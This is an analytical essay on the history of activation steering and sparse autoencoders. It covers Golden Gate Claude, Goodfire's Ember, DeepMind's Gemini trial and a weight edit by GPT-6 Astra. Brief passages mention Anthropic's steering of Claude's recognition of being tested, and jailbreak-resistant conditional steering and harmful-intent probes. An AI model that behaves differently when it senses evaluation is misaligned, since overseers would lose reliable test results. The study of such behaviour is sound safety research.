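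Other researchers have returned to a simpler unit, the single neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's MLPs describe its computations as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder does, so researchers may not need to train a large dictionary of directions before tracing how a model reaches an answer. This doesn't show that changing one neuron would control a model as well as a good steering vector, which usually changes many neurons at once.

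### Whether this stage was still decentralised

There is little sign of a common plan behind this research. Blank and Bhatia worked at Stanford, and Cao's group worked at universities in Singapore and China. The assistant axis study came out of MATS and Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers, and used models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. For the Opus 4.6 experiment, Anthropic took some of its contrasting prompts from a public paper by Hua and colleagues. While Fraser-Taliente's group was developing NLAs, Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar method.

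Researchers also kept moving into companies, as they had after the CAA project. Christina Lu, who worked on the assistant axis, is an author of the NLA paper, which lists Anthropic as its authors' only affiliation.

But companies now had more influence over the direction of the research. A fellowship gives a company some say in who works on what. Anthropic also ran its test-recognition experiment on successive models with much the same method, which is closer to an organised testing programme than to individuals trying out an idea. NLAs need far more computing power than a steering vector because they involve training two copies of the model.

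The larger change was that outsiders could no longer check some of the results. Readers of the GPT-2-XL post could rerun its experiments. Anthropic and its partner Neuronpedia have put a demonstration of the assistant axis online, and Fraser-Taliente's group released its training code along with NLAs for open models. But someone without access to Claude's activations can't repeat the test-recognition experiments on Claude, or test whether a fifth vector has a larger effect than the four Anthropic chose.

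## Attempts to use steering in products

There is much less evidence of steering in products than in research. Anthropic has demonstrated a steered chatbot to the public, and the start-up Goodfire has offered steering to developers as a service. But as of early December 2026, no company appears to have publicly confirmed that it routinely steers a model it serves to customers. Google DeepMind made the best-documented attempt to use steering this way, but abandoned it.

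### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, visitors to claude.ai could click a picture of a bridge and talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the chatbot would suggest spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When Willison (2024) asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

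Anthropic got the vector from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations, not from a contrast pair. One of the millions of directions the autoencoder found was active whenever the model read about the bridge or saw a picture of it, and the researchers increased that direction's strength. With an autoencoder, the user searches the directions it has already found for a concept instead of writing examples of it.

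Anthropic stressed that it hadn't told the model to play a part or fine-tuned it on extra text, and called the change "precise, surgical". That description fits the intervention better than its effect, because the chatbot struggled to stay on any other subject. The demonstration was good evidence that Anthropic could find a concept inside a large model and amplify it. But it gave little evidence that steering would be useful in a product, which needs a change that appears where people want it and nowhere else.

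### Goodfire's steering service

Goodfire released a chat interface for Llama 3 8B in September 2024 that let users adjust the model's features, meaning the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains the arithmetic. The autoencoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths h_1, h_2 and so on, then rebuilds x from them, with an error ε:

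x = h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + … + b + ε

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, and b is a fixed offset. Suppose a user sets the strength of feature j to z. Everything else stays the same, including the error, so the new activation is

x' = x + (z − h_j) d_j

This is the steering formula, with d_j as the vector and z − h_j as the coefficient. If the user sets a feature to 10, the coefficient is 10 at a token where the feature was 0, and 2 at a token where it was 8.

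Steering with some features reliably changed the model's behaviour, while steering with others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, but suppressing it often took several.

Goodfire then built Ember, a service for developers, which Contrary Research dates to December 2024. It ran Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on Goodfire's computers. Developers could search for features, change their strengths and save the result as a variant of the model. They could also describe the behaviour they wanted, and a tool called Auto Steer would choose the features and strengths. Goodfire designed Ember's interface to work with code written for OpenAI's.

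Ember also offered conditional steering, which could turn up a refusal feature only when the activations suggested a jailbreak. Goodfire tested this itself on a public set of jailbreak prompts and said it made the model much harder to jailbreak without reducing its performance or speed.

Goodfire openly described the side effects of simpler steering. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the team asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate.

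| Strength | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.6 | Full pirate style, with most facts right but the wrong size for the galaxy |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, with some quantities in nautical units |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong |

Claude graded the answers on coherence and pirate style, and still gave high marks at a steering strength of 1.4. A developer who tuned the feature by these grades alone could have shipped a model that gave wrong answers about the galaxy.

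An independent test, *Mind the Coherence Gap*, compared Auto Steer with prompting on both Llama models, using ten goals and 30 prompts for each. Plain prompting was about the best method overall. Auto Steer lowered the coherence score by about 0.6 points and still fell short on the intended behaviour.

It is unclear whether any customer served steered answers to its own users. Goodfire named Apollo Research, Haize Labs and the Japanese company Rakuten among Ember's early users. But the Rakuten example from a Goodfire talk, as listed by the conference organiser AI Engineer, is about detecting personal data in several languages, which involves reading a model's features rather than changing them.

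In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its research pages that it had deprecated the demo interface and the programming interface (API) that developers used. The notice gives no reason. The company wasn't short of money. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported that month that investors had valued it at $1.25 billion. By then Goodfire was promoting "intentional design", which means using interpretability to guide a model's training. Its newer product, Silico, is a platform where AI agents do machine-learning research. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives its price as $1,000 per user per month.

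Researchers can still use the features. Goodfire had released its autoencoders with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and Neuronpedia later added steering with the autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Google DeepMind's trial on Gemini

In a LessWrong post on 31 January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja described their attempt to steer Gemini. They hoped steering could use only a few dozen examples to improve the model beyond what prompting and fine-tuning could do. They also hoped staff could make a steering vector quickly enough to respond to a new jailbreak.

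CAA had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5. The team switched to BiDPO, a method that another group had published in 2024. It trains the vector instead of averaging activations. Take a question with a right and a wrong answer, and let

m(v) = log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

when we add v to the model's activations. Without steering, this preference is m(0). BiDPO keeps the weights fixed and adjusts v by gradient descent to reduce

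−log σ( β d [m(d·v) − m(0)] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), β is a positive constant, and d is either 1 or −1. When d is 1, the loss falls if adding v makes the model prefer the right answer more strongly. When d is −1, it falls if subtracting v makes the model prefer the right answer less. The same vector therefore learns to work in both directions. The team later found that training without this two-way feature worked about as well, and recommended the simpler version.

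The researchers trained the vectors on 256 questions from TruthfulQA. For comparison, they put the same questions in the prompt as worked examples and fine-tuned the model on them with LoRA. Partway through the project, Google updated Gemini 1.5.

| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Gemini 1.5, before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
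| BiDPO vector | About 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | About 92% | At least 95% |

After the update, the vector's gain rose slightly, from 16 to 17.6 percentage points. The gain from examples in the prompt rose much more, from about 4 points to 20, because the new model was much better at learning from them. The team concluded that steering had looked good at first partly because the old model made poor use of its prompt.

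Most of the other encouraging results disappeared too. Before the update, a single training step on a single question had raised accuracy by more than 10 points, and an AI judge had preferred the steered model's written answers 56.6% of the time. Afterwards, one question was no longer enough, and when the researchers rated the answers blind, they found the steered ones slightly worse. They also discovered that the labels were reversed in their copy of HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, so an apparent rise from 25% to 56% was actually a fall.

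The most relevant evidence for products came from a team inside Google that wanted to use the model. At first, the team strongly preferred the steered version to one with a system prompt. After the model update, the team strongly preferred the prompted version, even though Turner and Kurzeja had made a new vector for the new model.

They ended the project and called the result "largely negative". Steering might still work elsewhere, since they mainly tested truthfulness on one family of models. They also came to think that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was a poor test, because a vector could have picked up superficial patterns in the answers. A vector applied all the time lowered the model's MMLU scores when it reasoned step by step, so they had already decided that a production system would need conditional steering, and they remained hopeful about it.

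### A steering vector inside a weight edit

Steering reappeared in November 2026 under the name "weight-space programming". In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing 0.016% of its weights. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The group predicted that language models would soon optimise neural networks by reasoning about their weights.

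Qwen often gets stuck repeating the same few lines of reasoning. On MATH-500, 93% of its attempts reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without an answer. Barry (2026) explains how Astra dealt with this in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive passage of reasoning and a version that loops. It ran Qwen on all eight texts, took the mean difference in the residual stream between the looping and productive texts, and scaled it to length 1. Barry calls the resulting vector the "loop direction", u.

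Astra then changed weights in the MLPs of two layers. An MLP's last step multiplies its internal activations h by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. If w_j is the j-th column of W, the result is

Wh = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + …

In each of the two layers, Astra chose the 64 columns that pushed the stream most strongly along u in looping text, and replaced each with

w_j − 6 (u·w_j) u

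Suppose a column has a component of 2 along u. The edit changes it to 2 − 12 = −10, so the column now pushes away from looping five times as hard as it used to push towards it. Every change is a multiple of u, so the edited MLP adds

Wh + s u, where s = −6 × (sum of (u·w_j) h_j over the edited columns)

to the stream. We would get exactly the same model by leaving the weights alone and adding u to the residual stream with the coefficient s. The only difference from the simplest kind of steering is that s depends on the current activations.

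Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* and classify the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering. They improved the edit by keeping Astra's direction and training a "sensing vector" to set the strength. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's real attempts at problems.

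According to Barry's account of Astra's logs, finding the direction took 15 minutes, but choosing which columns to edit, and how strongly, took about eight hours of trial and error, a pattern familiar from tuning steering vectors. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the smallest changes that push looping tokens away from u while barely moving productive ones. This took a few minutes at most and changed about an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit. The new edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, and Astra's scored 50.9% in the same set-up.

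In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) compared Astra's edit with fine-tuning, which the MIT post had not done. Fine-tuning a small selection of Qwen's weights took two to nine minutes on one GPU. With up to 32,000 tokens per answer, the fine-tuned versions scored between 45.6% and 46.7%, and Astra's edit scored 52.1%. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, fine-tuning scored 39.5% and the edit 6.7%. When Syed trained only parts of the network whose activations hardly vary, the training in effect added a nearly constant vector to the residual stream. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model worked just as well.

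The MIT post opens with tests in which Astra read the raw weights of tiny networks without any tools. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the Qwen result came from a different technique, in which Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. The approach used on Qwen failed on Gemma 3 270M. Barry points out that this model rarely loops, so there was little looping to remove. This fits earlier evidence that steering can bring out an ability but not add one.

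Astra's work is still impressive, since it diagnosed the fault, chose a suitable method and carried it out. The method had been available in forum posts, papers and free code for three years, so Astra probably learned it in training, although the experiment can't show whether it remembered the method or worked it out on its own. Steering had become ordinary enough for an AI system to use it on an engineering problem, though the people reporting the result presented it as new.

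Building a steering vector into a model's weights also makes it harder to know how widely companies use steering. The edited model runs on ordinary software, and its file contains nothing labelled as a steering vector. A company could already be serving such a model without its customers knowing, so the lack of confirmed production use is weaker evidence that companies don't use steering than it first appears.

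### Why most products do without it

Steering takes almost no extra computation. Adding a vector to Qwen's residual stream takes 1,024 additions per token at each steered layer, while the model has about 800 million weights to apply. The larger burden is engineering. A company usually processes many customers' requests together, so if customers have different vectors, the software has to apply the right one to each request. Someone also has to make and test new vectors whenever the model changes. At Google DeepMind, faults in the underlying software took up several days of engineers' time and spoiled some of the results.

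Building one vector into the weights for everybody avoids the matching problem, but the alternatives then include fine-tuning, which did at least as well on Gemini, and newer ways of editing weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a 2026 conference paper, fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. Before it damaged the model's general abilities, the resulting edit often carried over to new situations better than activation steering did.

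Prompting is the harder alternative for steering to beat, as AxBench and the Gemini trial both found, but it takes up space in the model's context. If each of the 256 examples in the Gemini trial were 100 tokens long, they would use 25,600 tokens at the start of every conversation, while a steering vector would use none. This saving matters much less for the short instructions that most products need, and fine-tuning offers it too.

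Steering's more distinctive advantage is that an operator can turn it up or down while the model is running. Apple researchers developed *DSO*, which uses reinforcement learning to find steering operations that reduce bias and lets the operator choose how much performance to give up for fairness. But a product team would still hesitate because, in the pirate example, turning up the style also changed the facts in the model's answers.

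Steering therefore looks most useful when an operator needs an adjustable setting, or when a consistent fault keeps a model from using an ability it has, as with Qwen's loops. Most customer requests are simpler. A company that wants its chatbot to sound more formal can ask for that in one sentence, and if the Gemini trial is a guide, the next version of the model will follow that instruction better.

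## Comparison with research scaled up by large laboratories

Sparse autoencoders are the closest comparison for activation steering. They developed in the same years and work on the same activations, and Golden Gate Claude showed that their directions can also steer a model. But large laboratories gave them staff, computing power and a plan, while steering mostly grew through separate small projects. Comparing the two therefore gives some idea of how much the organisation of the research mattered.

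### Small beginnings

A model probably represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It can do this because only a few concepts matter at any one token, so their directions can overlap without much interference. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions from a large sample of activations, without labels. In the original version, if h_1, h_2 and so on are the feature strengths (zero or positive) for an activation x, training reduces

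|x − x̂|² + λ (h_1 + h_2 + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The squared error penalises mistakes, the sum of strengths penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them.

In 2022, three researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, mixed known directions into artificial activations and checked whether a sparse autoencoder could recover them. To their slight surprise, it could, even with a dictionary several times larger than necessary. Results from a small language model were less clear. They posted the work, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, on a forum early so that others could build on it.

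Others replicated Conjecture's toy experiment, although its code was proprietary. One group rewrote the experiment and put its version on GitHub. The group's write-up, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, mentions two more replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

The next project, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), was also small. A team of five studied models with 70 million and 410 million weights, and a training run took less than an hour on one GPU. To test the directions the autoencoders found, the team had GPT-4 describe the text that activated each one, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict activations on other text. The predictions were better than for random directions or principal components, though the advantage almost vanished in the last layer. The autoencoders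 also lost information. Replacing one layer's activations in the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40.

Anthropic published its own version, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a language model with only one layer, but trained on 8 billion activations and built dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. They found that more data made the features easier to interpret. The paper lists 24 authors, a very different kind of project from one that takes an hour on one GPU.

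### Three laboratories scale up

Scaling the method then became a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was offering to customers at the time. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. But about 65% of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that none of 10 million sample tokens activated them, which left roughly 12 million working features.

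Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) published OpenAI's version, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the following month. They kept a fixed number of the strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising feature strengths. With some other changes to training, this left only 7% of features dead in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4. The dictionary still lost a great deal of what GPT-4 had learned. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

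Outsiders couldn't do much with dictionaries for Claude or GPT-4 because those models' weights are private. Google DeepMind therefore built and released a set for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of the two smaller models and selected layers of the largest. The project used over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

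| Model studied | Published | Features | Training data | Listed authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 410M | September 2023 | Hundreds to thousands | 5 to 50 million activations | 5 |
| One-layer model at Anthropic | October 2023 | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion activations | 24 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Not stated | 26 |
| GPT-4 | June 2024 | 16 million | 40 billion tokens | 9 |
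| Gemma 2 | August 2024 | Over 30 million in total | 4 to 16 billion tokens per autoencoder | 10 |

The author counts are only a rough guide to team size, because they can include people who helped briefly and leave out engineers who maintained the computers.

The cost of an autoencoder grows faster than its dictionary. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of features n times the number of tokens. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed to finish training grew as about n^0.65, so the total grows as

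n × n^0.65 = n^1.65

A dictionary with ten times as many features takes about 45 times as much computing power. Larger language models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

Steering needs far less storage. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store 8 billion activations from one place in the 9B model, or roughly 14 kilobytes each. At that size, the 2,000 activations needed to compute a mean difference over 1,000 contrast pairs would take up about 28 megabytes.

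The gap is smaller if we count activations per direction. Training a dictionary of 131,072 features on eight billion activations takes about 61,000 per direction, only 30 times as many as the steering vector needed. Anthropic's researchers made a similar argument, that a dictionary is trained only once and finding a concept in it afterwards may take a single prompt, whereas each new steering vector needs its own examples. But most users of steering want only one direction, and a dictionary saves money only if people want many of the directions in it.

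The Anthropic team also tested simple subtraction, using the same few examples that had helped them find a feature. In most cases the resulting vector didn't steer Claude as intended, even where the feature did. The comparison is fair for someone with only a few examples, but it provides little evidence about CAA, which averages over hundreds of pairs.

### Google DeepMind lowers the priority

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025, the year after Gemma Scope came out, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving lower priority to fundamental research on the method.

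They had set out to find a practical task that autoencoders did well, and chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 requests, some with jailbreaks attached, and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

An ordinary probe was almost perfect on the new requests, although the researchers had expected classifiers built on a few clear features to cope best with the new jailbreaks. They had thought the probe more likely to fail because it can use anything in the activations, including accidental patterns in the training data. A classifier using one feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Probes trained on activations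 rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this didn't test whether autoencoders find the right concepts. Even a perfect dictionary might not beat a probe, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly what it has to detect. Marks thought interpretability would be most useful where such examples don't exist. For instance, researchers could use a dictionary to find gender information in an occupation classifier and remove it without any data labelled by gender.

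In reply, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said that the experiment was only one reason for the decision and that several other practical tests had failed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets. The known successes seemed narrow or contrived, and the autoencoders' dictionaries had flaws.

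One flaw of autoencoders is that their training objective can favour merging two concepts that the model represents separately. Suppose the concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and often appear together, giving the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder can rebuild this exactly with two features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2, or with a single feature along the diagonal, with strength √2, or about 1.41. The single feature has the lower penalty, so training will favour it if the pair is common enough.

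Marks's objection to the experiment is a good one, but it doesn't much weaken the case for the decision. If autoencoders were the breakthrough that many researchers had hoped for, some of the practical tests should have clearly favoured them. Smith and colleagues still found autoencoders useful for exploring data. For example, they learned from the features that prompts in their datasets differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the method's main problems.

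### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

Google kept building them after lowering their priority. Later in 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Work on larger models has also continued outside the big laboratories. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes how engineers collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights.

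The scientific case has weakened, though. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from known features, much as Conjecture had. This time the autoencoders explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real activations, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored as well for interpretability as fully trained ones. The artificial data may not closely resemble a real model's activations, but the result with random values is harder to dismiss, because interpretability scores were a large part of the evidence that the method worked.

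Nanda's own team moved towards simpler tools. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for testing research on tasks tied to concrete safety goals, rather than trying to understand a whole model. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's ability to recognise when it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

### Starting, checking and stopping

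A first experiment took about as long with autoencoders as with steering. Cunningham's group trained an autoencoder in less than an hour on one GPU, and Panickssery made her first sycophancy vector in about half an hour. On a bigger model, steering still took only a few runs, each needing somewhat more compute, but a good autoencoder required billions of activations and people to run the training. Volunteers trained and released autoencoders for small open models, but those for leading models came from the companies that owned the models.

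Steering also gave faster feedback. A user could read the changed text within minutes, while someone training an autoencoder had to finish the training, label the features and then find a way to tell whether they were any good. The quick feedback could mislead, because the early averages hid the inputs that moved the wrong way, but autoencoder researchers were also misled, and for longer. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of Kantamneni's group recall being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough simple baseline.

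The history of autoencoders makes me doubt that steering's benchmark came late because nobody was in charge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had plenty of resources, yet they used different measures of autoencoder quality, and none of them insisted on a common test in time to guide its own spending. In May 2024 a forum critic complained in *EIS XIII* that Anthropic had yet to show its autoencoders were more useful in practice than existing methods. That August, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that researchers still hadn't agreed on a reliable measure of quality. AxBench, which finally compared both steering vectors and autoencoders with prompting, came from a university in January 2025.

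Large laboratories were better at stopping a line of research because a whole group could move to other problems and explain why in public, as the DeepMind team did when it changed its mind about autoencoders. Nobody could do that for steering, and when Turner and Kurzeja ended their own Gemini trial in January 2025, other researchers carried on as before. But an individual who gives up on a steering vector loses only an afternoon's work, whereas a large project builds up equipment and expertise that make it harder to abandon. Smith's group suspected that the field as a whole had put too much into autoencoders.

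Projects at large laboratories can also end for reasons unrelated to their results. OpenAI's autoencoder work belonged to its Superalignment team, whose leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left before the paper came out. Gao et al. thank another colleague for supporting the project after the two left.

### Who took part, and who got the credit

Students and hobbyists could experiment with steering, but not on the best models. Templeton's group at Anthropic could study Claude 3 Sonnet 11 weeks after its release, while outside researchers were still working with Llama 2. Anthropic kept details of the model secret, including its size. Large open-weight models such as Kimi K2 have since narrowed the gap in access.

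Both routes involved a lot of duplicated work. Because Conjecture's code was private, researchers replicated one toy experiment at least three times. Then, within about four months of 2024, three companies published large sets of autoencoders, each with its own way of keeping the number of active features small. Several groups of steering researchers independently arrived at averaging differences over many examples. Some of this duplication was useful, because a result is more believable when different groups reproduce it. But the laboratories' duplication was more expensive, because rebuilding a training system for billions of activations costs far more than rebuilding a toy experiment.

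Early work received uneven credit. Bricken's group at Anthropic acknowledged the earlier independent reports. Hoagy Cunningham and Monte MacDiarmid, one of the five people who wrote the GPT-2-XL post, later joined the company and co-wrote the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. Other work received little notice. Under the DeepMind announcement, one commenter recalled a 2023 MATS project which had found that the difference between two class averages worked well for both steering and classification, while the direction from a linear probe classified well but couldn't steer. AxBench showed much the same contrast in 2025. The MATS result had appeared only as one figure in the 21-author *Representation Engineering* paper, and the commenter thought it should have been its own paper.

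### What steering borrowed from laboratories

Steering researchers could work cheaply because other companies had already paid to train the models. OpenAI trained GPT-2-XL, and Meta, Google and Alibaba trained the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that most later experiments used. None of these companies released its models for steering research, but without them researchers would have had very few models to work with.

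The laboratories also supplied test material. Anthropic's published question sets provided several of the CAA project's behaviours, including corrigibility and sycophancy, and most of the persona questions in Tan's reliability study. Researchers used GPT-4 and Claude to write examples and score answers. AxBench depended on laboratories for its models, concepts and examples. Wu and colleagues put the cost of each example below $0.00006, so the 144 for one concept cost less than a cent. The price was this low only because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini and was selling access to it.

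Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and mentoring through MATS were central resources too, though on a smaller scale.

The laboratories also borrowed from forum research. Anthropic's first autoencoder paper followed Conjecture's forum report, and its safety assessments later used vectors made by the same kind of subtraction as "Love" minus "Hate". Steering was decentralised in that many separate people decided what to try, but it was never independent of large organisations.

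### Did the organisation make the difference?

The way research was organised probably had little effect on the spread of activation steering. Steering seems to have spread mainly because it was simple and took little compute, and the early history of autoencoders is the best evidence for this. In 2023 the two methods had nearly the same support. MATS helped people working on both, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for the GPT-2-XL post, also supported a researcher on Cunningham's paper. Both methods had started on the same group of forums and ran on a single GPU. They diverged because steering a large model took only a few extra runs, while training an autoencoder to learn a good dictionary took an enormous amount of data. These requirements shaped how work on each method was organised more than the other way round.

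LoRA supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Microsoft introduced this low-compute form of fine-tuning in 2021, and it spread to companies, universities and hobbyists although it hadn't started on a forum. As with steering, other people could use it on their own models straight away.

The way the research was organised may still have affected what people did with the method. A company's research plan in 2023 is unlikely to have included vectors for fiction writers or for correcting a model's type predictions in code. Sceptics could also test steering without anyone's permission, but this depended as much on open models and published code as on the absence of a plan. Critics of autoencoders could likewise test them using Gemma Scope.

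A more basic problem with drawing lessons from steering is that people tell its history because it succeeded. Forum users have posted a great many ideas about AI, and most led nowhere. The typical LessWrong post tagged as activation engineering attracted little attention, and there is no record of how many of the ideas in these posts anyone else took up. A volunteer whose vector doesn't work usually has no reason to write about it. Failures at laboratories are sometimes easier to see. Bricken and colleagues, for example, explain at some length why they gave up on training models without superposition after spending a significant amount of time on it.

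We can't say which route is more efficient, because nobody has counted the failures. Suppose that each forum idea takes 200 hours of work and one in 50 succeeds. Each success then takes 10,000 hours. If laboratory projects take 20,000 hours each and half succeed, each success there takes 40,000 hours, so the forum looks more efficient. But if only one forum idea in 500 succeeds, each success takes 100,000 hours and the laboratory looks more efficient. I made these numbers up, and real successes differ in value as well as in the hours they take.

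### Research that could not have grown this way

Steering could grow through small projects because each experiment was useful by itself. A sycophancy vector for Llama 2 is just as useful whether or not someone else makes a refusal vector for Qwen. Much other research is different. To follow a computation through a model, researchers need to see what happens at every layer, which is why Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope autoencoders on all the layers of two models. Fifty volunteers would not have produced Gemma Scope by each training an autoencoder for whichever model and layer they liked. They would first have had to agree on a model, a dataset and a way of training, and someone would still have had to store the activations.

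Outsiders can't do work on closed models, such as Anthropic's test-recognition experiments on Claude, however many are willing to help. Volunteers also couldn't have trained GPT-4 or Claude, since a fraction of a training run doesn't give a fraction of the model's abilities.

AxBench shows that a benchmark does not have to come from a large laboratory, since a few university researchers could run it once the models and labels were public. For tools such as Gemma Scope, the most promising arrangement may be for one organisation to build the expensive part and give it away, as Google DeepMind did in 2024. Wu's group then used the Gemma Scope labels to build AxBench, on which sparse autoencoders did badly, and the DeepMind team cited that result among its reasons for turning to other work.
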